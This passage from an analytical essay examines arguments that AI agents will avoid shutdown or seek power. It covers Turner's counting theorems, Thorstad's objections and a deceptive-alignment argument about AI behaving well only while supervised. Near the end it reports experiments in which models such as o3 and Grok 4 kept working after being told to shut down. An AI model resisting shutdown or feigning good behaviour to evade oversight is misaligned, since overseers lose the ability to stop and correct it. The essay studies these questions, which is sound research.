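Some of these technical details matter a great deal. If the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the agent never shuts down, because collecting even a reward of 1 ten times beats collecting 4 once. If the same numbers are negative, it always shuts down, because a single penalty of 4 is better than ten penalties of 1. It also matters that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, it shuts down with probability 1 in 4,000. If it kept collecting the reward for being off, as in Turner and colleagues' two-room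 example, the probability would be 1 in 4.

### Whether training picks goals at random

The assumption of a random choice is the most doubtful one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake. They have never seen one before, but they have learned not to steal, so they walk away. They could instead steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children, but adding more misdeeds to the list doesn't make them much less likely to walk away. If experience placed no limits on what they valued in new situations, each added misdeed would make walking away less likely. Thorstad argues that trained models also learn general features, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to cases they haven't seen.

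*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) supports a similar point with an experiment in which researchers trained neural networks to add two four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Astronomically many functions fit all 992 answers. Because there are 19,999 possible sums, a function drawn at random from those that fit would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. Someone who counted these functions would have predicted that the networks couldn't solve new problems, but they learned to do so.

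A defender can answer that the $n/(n+1)$ result doesn't need a uniform choice, only that training is equally likely to produce each of the reward functions that differ only by these exchanges. That might be roughly true of an agent that had learned nothing relevant to being switched off, and Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience with shutdown requests. But a language model's training data includes a lot of text about switching machines off, so there is little reason to expect its training to treat shutdown like any other unfamiliar state.

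The CoinRun experiment is some evidence for each side but doesn't settle the matter. It shows that an agent can learn a goal its trainers didn't intend, even when every reward was correct. But the agent went to the end of the level, which was closely related to what it had done in training. An agent with randomly chosen rewards for the new states would have had no reason to go there.

A different argument does not rely on random choice. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an AI system with misaligned goals of broad scope would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. After training, the system would seek power more openly. This could explain how such goals survive training, but not why they appear. An agent that behaved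 well because it wanted to help would earn the same rewards, and training would reinforce that goal too.

### Turner's change of mind

In his dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world. He estimated about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. In his 2024 essay, he joked that he was an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them (the 2021 and 2022 papers). He also thought he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking.

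He blamed this on a mistaken view of reward. In current learning methods, reward mainly determines how strongly each experience changes the network. The trained network may do things that earned reward without having reward as its goal.

In the note he added to his exchange with Ngo, Turner wrote that the theorems are still interesting results about utility functions that an agent uses internally to plan. He also thought that the 2022 paper, unlike the one from 2021, had a chance of applying to realistic agents. If a network plans with a utility function over outcomes, the theorems apply to that function, but we still need to know how likely training is to produce each function.

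In his essay, he argued only that there is little evidence that future language models will become dangerous without anyone directing them towards large-scale tasks. He expressly excluded systems that developers train to act autonomously, and he remained worried about people who deliberately turn models into agents and give them large projects.

### What a count can say about one agent

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is the wrong premise for an argument about catastrophe. This objection, which he calls "premise shifting", applies even if agents are optimal. Turner partly answers it in his dissertation, where he uses the theorems to respond to people who say that we could simply turn off a misbehaving AI, which is the role Thorstad says a claim about shutdown can play.

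An agent could avoid shutdown by being useful, or by persuading the one person who controls the switch. One could argue that no such method is reliable while people can switch the agent off, so it has to take that power from them. Thorstad agrees that this would close the gap if agents regarded disempowering all of humanity as necessary. But to predict a takeover, we would have to show that the alternatives have a positive shortfall for most of the goals in question, and none of the theorems shows this.

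His second objection, the "motivational inertness" of relabelling, is that we can infer little about any one member of an orbit from the orbit as a whole. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these two values swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime has the highest value in three quarters of the 24 possible assignments, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one.

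The best reply is that the count, like Tarsney's symmetry condition, is meant to express an observer's ignorance, not to describe the agent's psychology. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should expect it to do what most relabellings favour. We know a lot about Thorstad, so the same count doesn't help us predict what he will do.

This reply succeeds, but it makes the prediction easy to overturn. Suppose we start out 80% confident that an agent would avoid shutdown, because it can reach four outcomes by staying active and only one by shutting down. We then test it twice, and it shuts down both times. If agents that want to avoid shutdown would comply with a test only 10% of the time, our confidence falls to 29% after the first test and 4% after the second. If they recognise tests and always comply, our confidence stays at 80%. Once we have evidence about an agent, the original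 count of outcomes matters much less, and most of the disagreement is about how to interpret the evidence.

Tarsney does not claim that real agents' goals are random, and he says he isn't defending the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.

### Several goals at once

Thorstad's third objection applies the point of his bank-robbery example to shutdown. In his paper on the shutdown problem, he argues that we can't predict whether an agent will protect itself without assumptions about all its goals and how much weight each has.

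For example, suppose a task will be finished with probability 0.9 if an agent ignores a request to shut down, and with probability 0.6 if it complies, because somebody else may finish the task. The agent assigns utility 1 to the task being finished and an additional $v$ to complying. Ignoring the request has expected utility 0.9, and complying has expected utility $0.6 + v$. Staying in operation makes the task more likely to be finished whatever $v$ is, but the agent complies if $v$ is greater than 0.3.

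A single utility function can represent several weighted goals, as it does here, so the theorems already cover such agents if the outcomes record everything the agent cares about, including whether it complied. But the class then contains agents with large values of $v$ as well as small ones, and the theorems give us no reason to expect training to produce the small ones. Assessing the objection therefore still requires knowing how goals arise.

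### Agents that people can ask to stop

The third premise concerns the agent's situation. In the same paper, Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. One of its conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Under all its conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers the outcome of shutdown will press it.

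Thorstad objects that this leaves out what the agent learns when someone asks it to stop. Suppose an agent values running normally at 1, shutting down at 0 and causing a catastrophe at −100. If it thinks running carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, running is worth about 0.9, so it prefers to continue. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 2%, running is worth about −1, so it prefers to shut down. An agent that also cares about respecting people's wishes has another reason to comply.

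This works only for agents that dislike what people would call a catastrophe. If pursuing the agent's goal is what would cause the harm, the agent may learn nothing from the request except that people intend to stop it. Thorstad accepts that someone could defend the theorem's relevance by arguing that agents will care little about human preferences. He thinks nobody has yet made this argument, and that the difficulty of making agents do everything we want doesn't show that they will care so little.

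Designers can also train an agent to behave in ways that a majority result would lead us to think unlikely. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins without preferring longer or shorter runs. For each length, the agents collected nearly as many coins as they could, but they chose between lengths almost at random. If a short run yields one coin and a longer run yields two, such an agent averages 1.5 coins, whereas an ordinary maximiser collects two. Thorstad regards this loss as a serious drawback because it grows with the number of coins available in the longer run.

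### Experiments with language models

The most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance that Thorstad found is a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

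Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they made clear that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. In a separate study of three leading models, a DeepMind team found no resistance once the instructions explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

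The study measured whether models stay in operation, not whether they gather resources. Staying in operation was also partly a response to the researchers' request to solve the problems, which shutdown would prevent. A model might have resisted shutdown because it valued finishing more than complying, or because it took the original request to be the more important instruction. The effect of clearer instructions fits both explanations.

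No result of this kind could refute a theorem over utility functions. If at least three quarters of the utility functions in an orbit favour staying active, a model that shuts down may have one of the others. It may also have no stable utility function over outcomes, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it. And if outcomes include the model's own actions, we can describe any pattern of resistance and compliance as maximising a utility function chosen to match it.

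Resistance doesn't confirm a theorem either, since the theorem already follows from its assumptions. The thirteen models also aren't thirteen independent draws from a weighting over goals, because companies trained them on much of the same text with similar methods, and the researchers gave them all the same task.

Experiments can, however, provide evidence about the premises we have to add. Researchers could give a model hundreds of tasks, including some that it has already finished when the shutdown is due, and record how often it resists. If it resisted about equally often whether or not work remained, unfinished work would be a poor explanation. If it accepted shutdown whenever the work was done, we would have little evidence that it resists shutdown for any other reason. The measured rates would describe that model on those tasks, so anyone predicting its behaviour elsewhere would have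 to show that the tasks there are similar.
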